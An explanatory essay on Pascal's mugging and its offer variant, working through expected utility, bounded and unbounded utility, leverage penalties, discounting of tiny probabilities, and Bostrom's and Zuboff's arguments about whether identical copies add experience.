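# Whether Vast Numbers of Copies of Oneself Could Make a Pascal's Offer Tempting

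## The offer, the reply to it, and the terms needed to judge them

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. A stranger demands something small and backs the demand with a promise or a threat so large that its tiny probability seems not to matter. The usual version involves a threat, but in a Pascal's Offer the stranger promises an enormous good in return for something small.

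According to LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* index of posts, one such offer appeared on 17 May 2011, when a contributor called XiXiDu opened a thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In it, a stranger claims to be the creator of the Matrix, the simulated world of the film. He says that if you kneel, praise him and kiss his feet, he will use his powers outside the simulation to run 3^^^^3 copies of you for 3^^^^3 years, with their "coherent extrapolated volition" fully satisfied. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined that phrase in his writing on how to build a friendly artificial intelligence. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry explains it as what an idealised version of us would want if we "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. So nobody can refuse the offer on the ground that the copies might get what they ask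 for and regret it.

XiXiDu asked whether such a promise should be considered less probable in proportion to the number of copies it offered. One commenter instead questioned how much the copies were worth, writing that having 3^^^^3 satisfied copies had less than double the utility of having two similarly satisfied copies. The commenter also found it hard to think of any tempting Pascal's Offer, because their utility function did not seem to reach the necessary extremes.

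The reply is short and depends heavily on the word "utility", whose technical meaning makes the claim more precise and more modest than it sounds.

### The size of the promise

The carets stand for up-arrows, a notation the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for numbers too large for ordinary exponents. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. A tower of just four threes equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe, roughly 10^80, has 81 digits.

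The stranger's number has one more arrow than 3^^^3. You can reach it by starting with three and repeatedly replacing the number you have with a tower of that many threes. This gives 3^^^3 after two rounds and the stranger's number after 3^^^3 − 1 rounds.

### Where the puzzle comes from

The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God, however small the chance that God exists. Infinite rewards cause problems of their own, and one reply to Pascal is that there are many other possible gods, whose infinite rewards and punishments seem to cancel out those of his God. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, stresses that the mugging involves no infinite utilities, so the known paradoxes of infinity don't explain it.

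Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named the puzzle and gave its first form, in which someone demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky worried that the number of people at stake can grow much faster than the probability of the threat falls. Under formal versions of Occam's razor, each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. But a very short program can specify a very large number. Going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 adds only one character, so the probability hardly falls while the number of people at stake grows past anything one can picture. The rest of the story, such as the magic powers, makes the threat far less probable, but that hardly helps. Yudkowsky notes that if 3^^^^3 is multiplied by a decimal with as many zeros after the point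 as there are letters in the Bible, followed by a 1, the result is still pretty much 3^^^^3.

He had in mind an artificial agent that would faithfully carry out this multiplication where a person would dismiss the offer. He had no solution, but he wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than hand over the five dollars because it seemed rational.

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom rewrote the puzzle as a dialogue between Pascal and an unarmed mugger, replacing the threat with an offer. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet and puts the chance that the mugger can work magic at one in 10 quadrillion. They agree that the ten livres are worth one happy day, which they call one "util". A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would then have an expected value of one util, the same as the ten livres. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which raises the expected gain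 to 100 utils, and Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. But the calculation assumes that every happy day is worth one util, so that the quadrillionth counts as much as the first. The LessWrong commenter denied this sort of assumption about copies.

Offers have turned up in the literature ever since. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) a poorly dressed person in the street offers to save a googolplex of lives, 10^(10^100), for five dollars. (A tower of five threes is already larger than that.)

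### What a utility is

The simplest rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the products. Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The toss has an expected value of $1 (half of $6 minus half of $4), so an agent that cares only about its average winnings will take it.

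Few people care about money in quite that way, and copies do not come with a price, so decision theorists put utilities in place of dollars. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all the outcomes o that might follow, of

P(o given A) × U(o),

where P is a probability and U the utility of the outcome. An expected-utility maximiser picks the act for which this sum is largest. There is a dispute about what "given A" should mean, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome on the act; causal decision theorists ask what the act would bring about. The stranger's offer does not turn on it, since the kneeling is supposed to bring the copies about.

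In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theory showing that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some function. That function is what they meant by utility. In their theory, U encodes preferences a person already has, rather than an amount of pleasure or satisfaction that someone could measure first and then put into the formula.

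*Expected Utilities*, an online introduction to the subject, describes how to assign numbers to utilities. Suppose you like outcome A best, C least, and B in between, and there is a lottery in which every ticket wins either A or C. If you would be indifferent between the lottery and having B for certain when 70 per cent of the tickets win A, then B has 70 per cent of the utility of A, with C as the zero point.

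### What "less than double" amounts to

Let A be 3^^^^3 satisfied copies, B two satisfied copies, and C no copies, with your own life going on as before. If A has less than double the utility of B, you would give up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were more than half. The commenter is therefore committed to preferring two copies for certain to a coin toss that yields 3^^^^3 copies on heads and none on tails.

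Put that way, the claim sounds much less strange. Many people would take the two copies, although someone who cared about all those lives for the sake of the people living them might well want to toss the coin. A person who valued each additional copy as much as the last would give up two certain copies for any chance of the big prize greater than two in 3^^^^3.

The agent's preferences do not fix a zero point for utility. Adding a hundred to every utility leaves the agent's choices unchanged but changes the ratios between the utilities. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. "Less than double" therefore has a definite meaning only once we choose which outcome has zero utility, and having no copies is the natural candidate.

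Another participant in the thread replied that, in that case, they would take the commenter's lottery tickets. The commenter answered that they would gladly trade the tickets for anything with more utility. I take the joke to be that someone unmoved by astronomical prizes must also place little value on ordinary long shots. This does not follow, because a cash jackpot may fall well within the range where the commenter's utility still rises steeply.

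The stranger could leave out the copies and directly promise 3^^^^3 units of utility, by the victim's own measure. Contributors to the earlier debate had suggested stating the threat in the same way, in units of disutility. An expected-utility maximiser who agrees that a prize has that much utility cannot then refuse a gamble on it whose expected utility exceeds the price, because utilities are defined by which gambles a person would accept. But if no possible outcome would have a utility of 3^^^^3 for the victim, the stranger is promising something impossible, like cooling a room to below absolute zero.

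### Utility and value

Because utilities come from choices between gambles, a person's feelings about risk affect them. *Expected Utilities* remarks that choosing a lottery is curious, since you can buy a ticket but can't choose the winning one. So a preference for B over the lottery might reflect what you think of B and A, or what you think of taking chances.

We therefore need to distinguish utility from value, which is how good an outcome is for some person or for the world. Suppose Anna believes that 3^^^^3 satisfied copies are exactly 3^^^^3 times as good as one, but hates the thought of ending up with none when she could have had two. Ben is happy to gamble whenever the average value is higher, but he believes that two copies provide nearly all the good that any number of copies could. Both take the two copies instead of gambling. They could also make the same choices about every other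 gamble over copies. They would then have the same utility function, even though they disagree enormously about how much good the stranger is promising.

The commenter spoke only of utility, so the reply fits either Ben's view or Anna's. How one would argue against it depends on which view is meant. Showing that identical lives each add as much good as the last would refute Ben but not Anna. To answer Anna, one would have to show that her caution is unreasonable, perhaps because the copies stand to lose by it.

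### Three shapes of growth

Utility and value can each grow with the number of copies in broadly three ways. Growth may be linear, so that twice as many copies count twice as much. It may show diminishing returns, with each further copy adding less than the one before, but the total still passing any given level if there are enough copies. Or the total may be bounded above, meaning that it never exceeds some finite ceiling, however many copies there are. Diminishing returns that approach a ceiling are called saturation.

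Ordinary diminishing returns weaken the stranger's offer much less than one might expect. Suppose utility grows as the square root of n, the number of copies. Eight copies then have double the utility of two, and any larger number exceeds the commenter's limit. The logarithm of n + 1 grows far more slowly, but it also doubles between two copies and eight. Such functions also leave the prize enormous. Taking the base-three logarithm of a tower of threes removes only one three from the bottom, so shrinking even 3^^^3 to a number you could write out in full would take more than seven trillion successive logarithms.

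Suppose utility has a ceiling, so that n copies have a utility of n/(n + 1). Two copies then have a utility of 2/3, and no number of copies reaches 1, so 3^^^^3 copies have just under one and a half times the utility of two.

The "less than double" remark does not strictly prove that the commenter's utility has a ceiling. For example, the utility of n copies could be n/(n + 1) plus a hundredth for each arrow needed to write n down. At 3^^^^3 copies, the arrows add only four hundredths, so the utility is still less than double that of two copies. But this function has no upper limit, so a stranger could raise the utility as high as he liked by using enough arrows. I doubt that anyone's preferences look like this, and the commenter's further remark about a utility function that does not reach such extremes is most naturally read as a claim about a ceiling.

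A ceiling is also different from a cut-off. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes the fix as counting any promise above the upper bound as worth nothing, so an agent with a bound of 20 billion treats an offer of 100 quadrillion as zero. Such an agent would prefer 19 billion to 21 billion, which is absurd. An agent with a ceiling of 20 billion avoids this by counting the offer as 20 billion. If it thinks the chance of getting paid is one in a quadrillion, the expected gain is 0.00002, so it still keeps its $20.

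Whether utility should have an upper bound remains an open question. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025), a LessWrong post on where people draw the line, still lists the option of assuming that utility is unbounded, multiplying one's best estimates, and paying whenever the product is high enough.

Someone who accepts "less than double" might still have reason to kiss the stranger's feet. The remark compares 3^^^^3 copies with two, and the two would presumably also be satisfied for 3^^^^3 years. If two lives that long already had a utility vastly greater than the disutility of kissing a stranger's feet, then a prize with not quite twice that utility could justify doing it even if the stranger were very unlikely to deliver. The case for refusing therefore depends on the commenter's other claim, that nothing the stranger could promise has enough utility to justify the small favour he wants.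 How much would be enough depends on how likely he is to deliver.

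## How large a utility would make the offer worth accepting

Suppose that refusing leaves your utility at zero, and that kneeling costs you an amount c whether or not the stranger keeps his word. If he does keep it, you gain G, the utility of the copies. When the probability that he will is p, accepting has an expected utility of

p × G − c.

Accepting the offer raises your expected utility whenever the probability p of receiving the prize exceeds c/G, where c is the utility you give up and G is the utility of the prize. If the prize is worth a thousand times what you give up, the offer is worth accepting at any probability above one in a thousand.

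Strictly, p is the chance of getting the copies if you kneel minus the chance if you don't. The stranger might make them anyway, or he might despise flattery and reward only those who refuse. Yudkowsky argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that such possibilities need not cancel out exactly, and that the stranger's words are at least slight evidence for one possibility over its opposite. With 3^^^^3 copies at stake, even a slight difference may make the offer worth accepting.

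Suppose one satisfied copy has a utility of about 1 and doing the favour has a disutility of one millionth. You would then be just willing to do it for a one-in-a-million chance of a single satisfied copy. If such a copy is worth as much to you as thirty more good years of your own life, doing the favour is as bad as losing about sixteen minutes of good life, which seems reasonable for kissing a stranger's feet. Someone who thinks that a copy living for 3^^^^3 years is worth vastly more than thirty years should make the disutility a correspondingly smaller fraction of the copy's utility.

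### Without a ceiling, some promise is always large enough

If every copy counts as much as the last, N copies have a utility of N and the break-even probability is 10^-6/N. If you think the chance that the stranger will deliver is one in a googol (10^100), he has to promise more than 10^94 copies, but 3^^^^3 is so much larger that the offer would be worth accepting even at odds of one in a googolplex.

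The same goes for any utility function with no ceiling. Dividing the utility the agent would give up by any probability above zero, however small, gives a finite number, and a function with no ceiling eventually exceeds every finite number. So the agent would accept a large enough promise, provided the stranger can enlarge his promise without lowering the probability that he will keep it.

The person making the offer can also ask for more than a small favour. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call a theory reckless if it prefers an arbitrarily tiny chance of some large enough payoff to any sure good. They prove that a theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless exactly when value has no ceiling. If value has no ceiling, then for any sure good and any probability p, some payoff is worth more than 1/p times as much as the sure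 good, so a chance p of that payoff has the higher expected value. The same proof works for utility. An agent whose utility has no ceiling would therefore give up the rest of a happy life for the promise of a large enough payoff, however small the probability of receiving it.

In practice, a larger promise is usually a little harder to believe. This keeps the offer from becoming worth accepting only if the probability falls at least as fast as the utility rises. But as Yudkowsky noted when he first posed the puzzle, adding an arrow to the promised number in Knuth's up-arrow notation makes it vastly larger while hardly lowering the probability.

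### Four ways of counting copies

Here are four utility functions that each give a single copy a utility of about 1. The "low ceiling" fits the LessWrong commenter's claim: two copies have a utility of 4/3, and no number of copies reaches 2. The "high ceiling" uses K = 10^36. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) suggests this figure through a hypothetical in which getting halfway to a ceiling might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas.

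| Utility of N copies | Utility of 10^100 copies | Break-even probability | Utility of 3^^^^3 copies | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: N | 10^100 | 10^-106 | 3^^^^3 | 10^-6 / 3^^^^3 |
| Logarithmic: log2(N + 1) | about 332 | 3 × 10^-9 | far above 3^^^3 | far below 10^-6 / 3^^^3 |
| Low ceiling: 2N/(N + 1) | just under 2 | 5 × 10^-7 | just under 2 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| High ceiling: KN/(N + K) | just under 10^36 | 10^-42 | just under 10^36 | 10^-42 |

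For the agent with the low utility ceiling, the size of the promise hardly matters. This agent would kneel for one copy if the chance that the stranger would deliver were better than one in a million, and for 3^^^^3 copies if it were better than one in two million. Raising the offer from one copy to 3^^^^3 therefore only halves the break-even probability. The stranger would do better to ask for less. If he asked only for a nod, with a thousandth of the disutility of kneeling, the break-even probability for 3^^^^3 copies would fall to 5 × 10^-10.

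The high ceiling gives much less protection. Suppose the agent's credence in the stranger is 2^-130, or about 7 × 10^-40, which is the probability of correctly predicting 130 tosses of a fair coin. Multiplying this by 10^36 gives an expected gain of about 7 × 10^-4, some 700 times the loss from kneeling, so the agent kneels. At a credence of 2^-140, or about 7 × 10^-43, the expected gain is only about 7 × 10^-7. This is less than the loss from kneeling, so the agent refuses.

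The decision therefore depends on ten extra coin tosses, and probably no one could estimate the stranger's honesty that precisely. Bostrom's Pascal, who gave his mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, would be far from refusing, because with the high ceiling and the same sacrifice his expected gain would be 10^20. An agent who kneels once at such odds will kneel again for the next stranger, since the earlier one almost certainly delivered nothing. After a million such favours, the agent would have given up as much utility as a satisfied copy provides, with almost no chance of having received anything.

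A ceiling protects an agent only if it is low enough given the price and the agent's credence in the offer. The right credence could be very low. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky suggests that it might take more than 332 bits to write out the Matrix Lord's story as a formal hypothesis, including the laws of the higher universe and the state of mind that leads him to make the offer. That would put the prior probability below 10^-100, and the agent with the high ceiling could then comfortably refuse.

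Yudkowsky's mugger questions whether a fallible human can be that sure of anything, and asks his victim whether he could make 3^^^3 statements in a row and be wrong only about once. The victim admits that he couldn't, but replies that his general fallibility can't raise the probability of every strange hypothesis, because the probabilities of incompatible hypotheses would then add up to more than one. The coin tosses support his reply, since before 140 tosses, anyone who believes the coin is fair must give each possible sequence a probability of 2^-140.

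### Why a logarithm does not help

Diminishing returns lead to a ceiling only if they diminish fast enough. If each copy adds half as much as the one before, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never reaches 2. If instead the second copy adds a half, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes a googol copies to reach about 231. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about risk aversion, the preference for a sure payoff over a gamble with the same average payoff. In expected utility theory, risk aversion requires each further unit of payoff to add less utility than the last, but this alone doesn't put a ceiling on utility.

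Logarithmic utility grows about as slowly as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, and it protects an agent well against promises that are only astronomically large. An agent with this utility values a googol copies at about 332 and would accept the offer only at odds better than one in 300 million. At a credence of 2^-130, this agent would refuse a googol copies, while the agent with the high ceiling would accept them.

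Up-arrows reverse the result. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, and taking its base-3 logarithm removes only one of them. The base-2 logarithm is only about 1.6 times larger than what remains. The stranger can therefore make up for the loss by adding one more three to the tower. More generally, promising about 2^N copies to a logarithmic agent has the same effect as promising N copies to a linear one, and it takes only a few more words to say.

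The same problem arose earlier in the St Petersburg gamble. A simple version pays 2 ducats with probability 1/2, 4 ducats with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one ducat to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play. If the utility of money is its base-2 logarithm, the prizes have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the expected utility is 2. But if the prizes grow faster, to 2^2, 2^4, 2^8 and so on, their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite. Someone can design a gamble with infinite expected utility for any utility function without a ceiling, an observation that Beckstead and Thomas trace back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

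In 2026, a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why anyone should posit a hard ceiling when a logarithm also has diminishing returns. The reader was discussing the repugnant conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a utopia. The reader acknowledged that this conclusion still follows with a logarithm, but requires 10^n lives instead of n.

Functions that grow even more slowly do no better. If utility rises by a hundredth for every arrow needed to write N, the stranger can promise the number written as two threes with 10^38 arrows between them, which is easy to describe. Its utility is about 10^36, as high as the high ceiling, and he could use even more arrows. A theorem by Peter de Blanc suggests that the problem is much more general and would arise even if no stranger ever made an offer.

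### "I'll have your lottery tickets, then!"

The participant who made this retort would get the commenter's tickets cheaply only if the commenter's utility for money had a very low ceiling.

A lottery ticket with one chance in 300 million of winning $300 million is worth exactly a dollar to someone who values every dollar equally. Suppose two other people each get a utility of Km/(m + K) from m dollars, where K is the ceiling on their utility. K is a trillion for the first person and a million for the second. To the first, the jackpot is still worth almost $300 million, and the ticket is worth 99.97 cents. To the second, the jackpot is worth a little under $1 million, and the ticket is worth a third of a cent.

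Only the second of these people would sell you the ticket for a penny, so the retort is a reasonable test of how low a ceiling is, but it can't show that having one is a mistake. The commenter was also talking about copies, and a person might soon have enough copies of themselves and still want much more money.

Any expected-utility maximiser could give the commenter's answer, including one whose tickets were selling for a third of a cent. It would have been better to say how much they would give up for the chance. On the low ceiling, a one-in-ten-million chance of any number of copies is worth at most 2 × 10^-7. If a utility of one millionth equals sixteen minutes of good life, that is about three minutes. People who find this absurdly low have probably rejected the low ceiling for copies, whether or not they accept it for money.

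### Making large promises less probable

Other replies keep the utilities unchanged and try to make the probability fall as the promise grows. Suppose the probability of getting N copies is q/N, where q is the agent's credence in the rest of the stranger's story. For a linear agent the expected gain is then N × q/N = q, whatever number the stranger names. The agent treats an offer of 3^^^^3 copies the same as an offer of one, and kneels only if q exceeds one millionth. To bound the agent's losses, *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a prior probability that falls in proportion to the promised payoff.

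Why should probabilities behave like that? One participant in the 2011 thread argued that 3^^^^3 is simple only in our notation. In another language, its shortest description might be as long as the number itself, and perhaps the short and long descriptions balance out when averaged over all languages. Another participant replied that whatever is short in one language is fairly short in any other, because you can always include a translator. The translator adds only a fixed length, which does little to offset numbers that grow this fast.

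In the original post on LessWrong, Yudkowsky considered a penalty for hypotheses that require a great deal of computation. This would make hypotheses involving 3^^^^3 simulated lives improbable enough to ignore. It would also suggest that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes far less computation than real galaxies.

Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed a better reason. If the fates of 3^^^^3 people all depend on one person's choice, then almost everyone involved is affected by the choice rather than making it. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore think it extremely unlikely that you are the one who chooses. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, because the probability that you are in that position falls in proportion to the number of people whose fate you would decide. He allows for ten people sharing responsibility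 for a fate and for ten such decisions in each person's life, which raises the probability only to 100 in N, where N is the number of people affected. The idea fits the stranger's offer well, because if he is honest, nearly everyone who shares your identity will be one of his copies, and only one of you was asked to kneel.

He could try to get round this by offering to simulate the whole universe up to now, many times, and to give everyone in the simulations a splendid life from then on. Each simulated version of you would also face him, so your position would no longer be unusual.

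A more serious objection is that the argument works only when the payoff consists of beings who make decisions. A participant in the thread imagined "glargs", objects that have moral worth but can't decide anything. You could never have found yourself to be a glarg, so it isn't surprising that you are the one who decides what happens to 3^^^3 of them. The stranger could also promise all his years to a single copy, so that only one person is affected. Yudkowsky's version of the penalty can handle both cases by counting nodes in the network of causes and effects instead of people. A randomly chosen node is very unlikely to have unique influence over 3^^^3 others, whether or not they can think, and both the glargs and the long life contain enormous numbers of nodes. It's less clear that the penalty would cover a single, brief experience of unimaginable value, if such a thing is possible.

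### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* describes a man who assigns a probability of less than one in a googolplex to a mugger's claim that five dollars will save a googolplex of lives. The mugger then tears open the sky and reveals himself at a console with a button that will save them all. The man still refuses. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, he would need something like a googol bits of evidence, and his eyes deliver about a megabit per second. It would always be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the scene.

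A few days later a colleague at his physics institute shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. But the equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. This would give people now alive influence over all of them, so he concludes that the equations must be wrong.

The penalty does no such harm when the stakes are the size of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies could one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived might decide whether they do. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around the room.

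A partial remedy for the larger numbers is to keep the penalty and still multiply the probability by the number of lives. Suppose the prior probability that the mugger is honest is 1 in 3^^^3, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is. The probability rises to a billion in 3^^^3, and multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars. The victim now pays, and his decision depends on the strength of the evidence, however many lives the mugger claims to save.

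Yudkowsky is uneasy about this because the victim hands over the money while still almost certain that it will do no good. If Yudkowsky actually saw the hole in the sky, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign so tiny a prior, and he would start listening. Being asked to imagine the hole is not enough to make him do so.

The leverage penalty also isn't enough on its own. Without evidence, a probability of exactly 1 in 3^^^3 of saving 3^^^3 lives has an expected value of one life, which is well worth five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore adds the usual penalty for complexity, which corresponds to q in the calculation above. In 2013 he could think of no better prior than this combination, but he still called the problem "wide-open".

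### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler approach would be to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The chance that the stranger will deliver surely falls below any sensible threshold, so you could keep your linear utilities and still turn down the offer. Beckstead and Thomas call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who recommended it in a letter of 1714.

As it stands, the rule doesn't work, because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely you describe it. Suppose you have an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways. If you describe them finely enough, each has a probability below the threshold, so following the rule would mean ignoring them all. And if someone picks your remaining lifespan at random from all the lengths between zero and one year, every exact length has a probability of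 zero.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule before criticising it. In their version, an agent ranks the possible outcomes of each act from worst to best and sets aside the extremes at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold. The agent then compares acts by the average value of the remaining outcomes, using the extremes only to break ties. An agent who follows this rule refuses the stranger's offer, because once the improbable reward is set aside, the only remaining outcome of accepting is kneeling without reward.

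The repaired rule still has odd consequences near the threshold. If the probability of creating 10^80 lives were a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, that prospect would be no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a per cent higher. The rule also blocks fewer long shots than it seems to. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no upper limit, a 0.000011 chance of some vast payoff beats any sure good. So if the stranger can raise your credence to eleven in a million, he can again ask for everything you have.

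A contribution to the EA Forum discussion *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that we can divide a sensible precaution into parts that each look negligible. Its example is crossing the road without looking both ways, with a guessed risk of about eight in a million each time. This is below the threshold of 0.00001, so a person who applied the rule to each crossing would never look. Over seventy years of daily crossings, the total risk would be nearly one in five. The person could instead apply the rule to a lifetime of crossings, but would then need a principle for deciding which risks to group together.

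An agent with a ceiling on its utility needs no such principle, because the break-even probability depends on how much utility the agent gives up by acting. If sixteen minutes are worth a millionth, the three seconds it takes to look both ways are worth about 3 × 10^-9. If the life it might save has a utility of 1, looking is worthwhile at any risk above three in a billion. So even with the low ceiling, the agent would look before crossing when the risk was one in ten million, but would refuse to kneel for 3^^^^3 copies at the same odds.

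## Whether an identical copy adds any experience

The break-even probabilities above assume that N copies can add N times as much satisfied life as one. But if the copies live in identical surroundings, they will have exactly the same experiences, and it isn't obvious that a second copy adds any experience to the first. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two physically identical brains, either of which would produce a certain experience if the other did not exist. He asks whether two experiences occur when both brains exist, or only one, which both brains produce.

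Bostrom calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. The question is about how many experiences there are and leaves open how many persons, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share one. He thinks the question is about more than words, because the two answers lead to different conclusions about what we ought to do and what we can learn.

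### The case for Duplication

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain and pleasure give no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. Bostrom finds this far-fetched.

Bostrom then considers an infinite universe, which he thinks the cosmological evidence makes quite likely. Chance processes have some probability, however tiny, of producing a human brain in any possible state, so every such state will almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we do. If identical brain states share a single experience, as Unification holds, then every possible human experience occurs anyway, and nobody can cause or prevent a pain. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can affect what experiences there are, so he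 rejects Unification.

An infinite universe is also a problem for Duplication, since one more headache does not increase an infinite total. But if Duplication is true, someone who causes a headache has at least caused one that would not otherwise have happened.

Bostrom next argues that, in an infinite universe, Unification would stop measurements from counting as evidence. Suppose the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some deceived observers will still seem to measure 3.1 kelvin. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because far more observers see 2.7 than 3.1. If Unification is true, this difference disappears, because each exact experience occurs only once however many observers have it, and there are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 2.7 as of reading 3.1. Even if there were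 more possible experiences of reading 2.7, that would be true whatever the actual temperature was, so the reading would not be evidence about the temperature.

He also appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered states that another brain had already gone through. This argument is less persuasive, because a believer in Unification can reply that the experience belongs equally to every brain in that state, so no brain stops producing experience.

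The arguments about pain and evidence are harder to answer. Bostrom grants that a defender of Unification might find another way to avoid the bad consequences, though he expects it to be less natural. The defender could give an experience more weight when more brains have it, but that would concede most of what Duplication was meant to establish.

### Zuboff's brain exchange

The only explicit opinion Bostrom could find in the literature was that of the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who favoured Unification. *One Self* (Zuboff 1990) describes a thought experiment in which a mad scientist has removed your brain and put it at one end of an operating table, with a perfect duplicate at the other. The scientist feeds both brains the signals that yours would have received if he had left it in your head.

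He then swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, so quickly that the activity in both continues undisturbed. It seems natural to think that you stay where you are. He swaps the second quarter, then the third and the fourth, and each time it seems just as natural to think that you stay. But now all the matter of your brain is at the other end of the table. If the scientist had picked up the two whole brains and swapped them, we would have said that you moved.

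Both procedures produce the same arrangement, and Zuboff found it implausible that the history alone could determine where you ended up. He concluded that you had never been at one end rather than the other, and that a single experience had occurred in both brains from the start.

Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has only one novel, with one character called Huck. Swapping the first halves of the two copies changes the copies but not the novel, and destroying one copy does not destroy the novel. As a young man anxious about death, Zuboff took hope from this, because in a large enough universe an experience cut short here would continue somewhere else.

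Bostrom replies that Duplication requires only that each lump of brain matter has its own experience, so there are two experiences throughout, whether the brains changed places or stayed put and exchanged their matter. This seems right. If workers gradually exchanged the planks of two identical boats, it would become hard to say which boat was which, but nobody would conclude that there had only ever been one boat. The comparison with a novel doesn't settle whether a copy adds an experience, because an experience might be more like a performance than a play, and two theatres that stage *Hamlet* identically give two performances.

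Zuboff later added an argument from probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because particular matter came together in a particular way, which was extremely unlikely. If any matter in the right arrangement would have been you, your existence was much more likely. He compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads, which is 2^1000 times more probable if the coins are double-headed than if they are fair.

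Zuboff uses an example to argue that your existence can be evidence even though you could never have noticed failing to exist. You are asleep, and your mother will wake you only if one of your aunts calls from the bookshop to say she has found *Huckleberry Finn*. One aunt would accept any copy, the other only the copy nearest the shop's telephone. If your mother wakes you, you should suspect that the less fussy aunt called, even though you couldn't have noticed not being woken.

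The comparison works only if there was already a definite "you" who might have missed out on existing, as the sleeper might have missed being woken. Someone who thinks you are a particular living organism will deny this. The argument is also about persons, and Zuboff eventually concludes that all conscious beings are the same person. Even if he is right, that person could have two indistinguishable experiences at once.

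### Splitting a computer in two

If Duplication is true, at what point does copying produce a second experience? To find out, Bostrom assumes that a powerful enough digital computer running the right program would have experiences. The program simulates both a mind and its surroundings, so two deterministic computers that start it in the same state will go through the same states for as long as both run. The two minds are then lock-step copies. Bostrom begins with a single computer made of copper wires and turns it into two:

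1. Electrical signals travel along a wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane that divides the wire lengthwise into an upper and a lower half. No current happens to cross it.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation, moves the two halves far apart and adjusts the power supply so that each carries the original current.

Doing the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate produces two complete computers. There was one stream of experience at step 1, and if Duplication is true, there are two after step 4. Imagining a plane can't have created the second stream, and step 4 only moves apart two systems that were already working independently. Bostrom therefore concludes that the insulation created it.

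Yet no current was crossing between the halves of the wire, so the insulation changed only what would have happened in other circumstances. Before step 3, if something had blocked the upper half, the current would have gone through the lower half. After step 3 it can't, and the two halves would compute different things if they received different inputs. Bostrom concludes from this that the number of minds depends on something like these facts about what would have happened.

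You could accept every step and still think the example counts against Duplication. Duplication would then imply that sliding insulation into a computer that runs a happy mind can double the happy experience without changing the path of any signal. The stranger could make some of his copies this way.

Bostrom next imagines making the change in step 3 gradually, for example by insulating the components one by one. A single duplicated logic gate is too simple to have an experience. But once a large enough part of the circuit has been duplicated for long enough, a fragment of the experience occurs twice. This fragment grows as more components are insulated, until the whole experience occurs twice.

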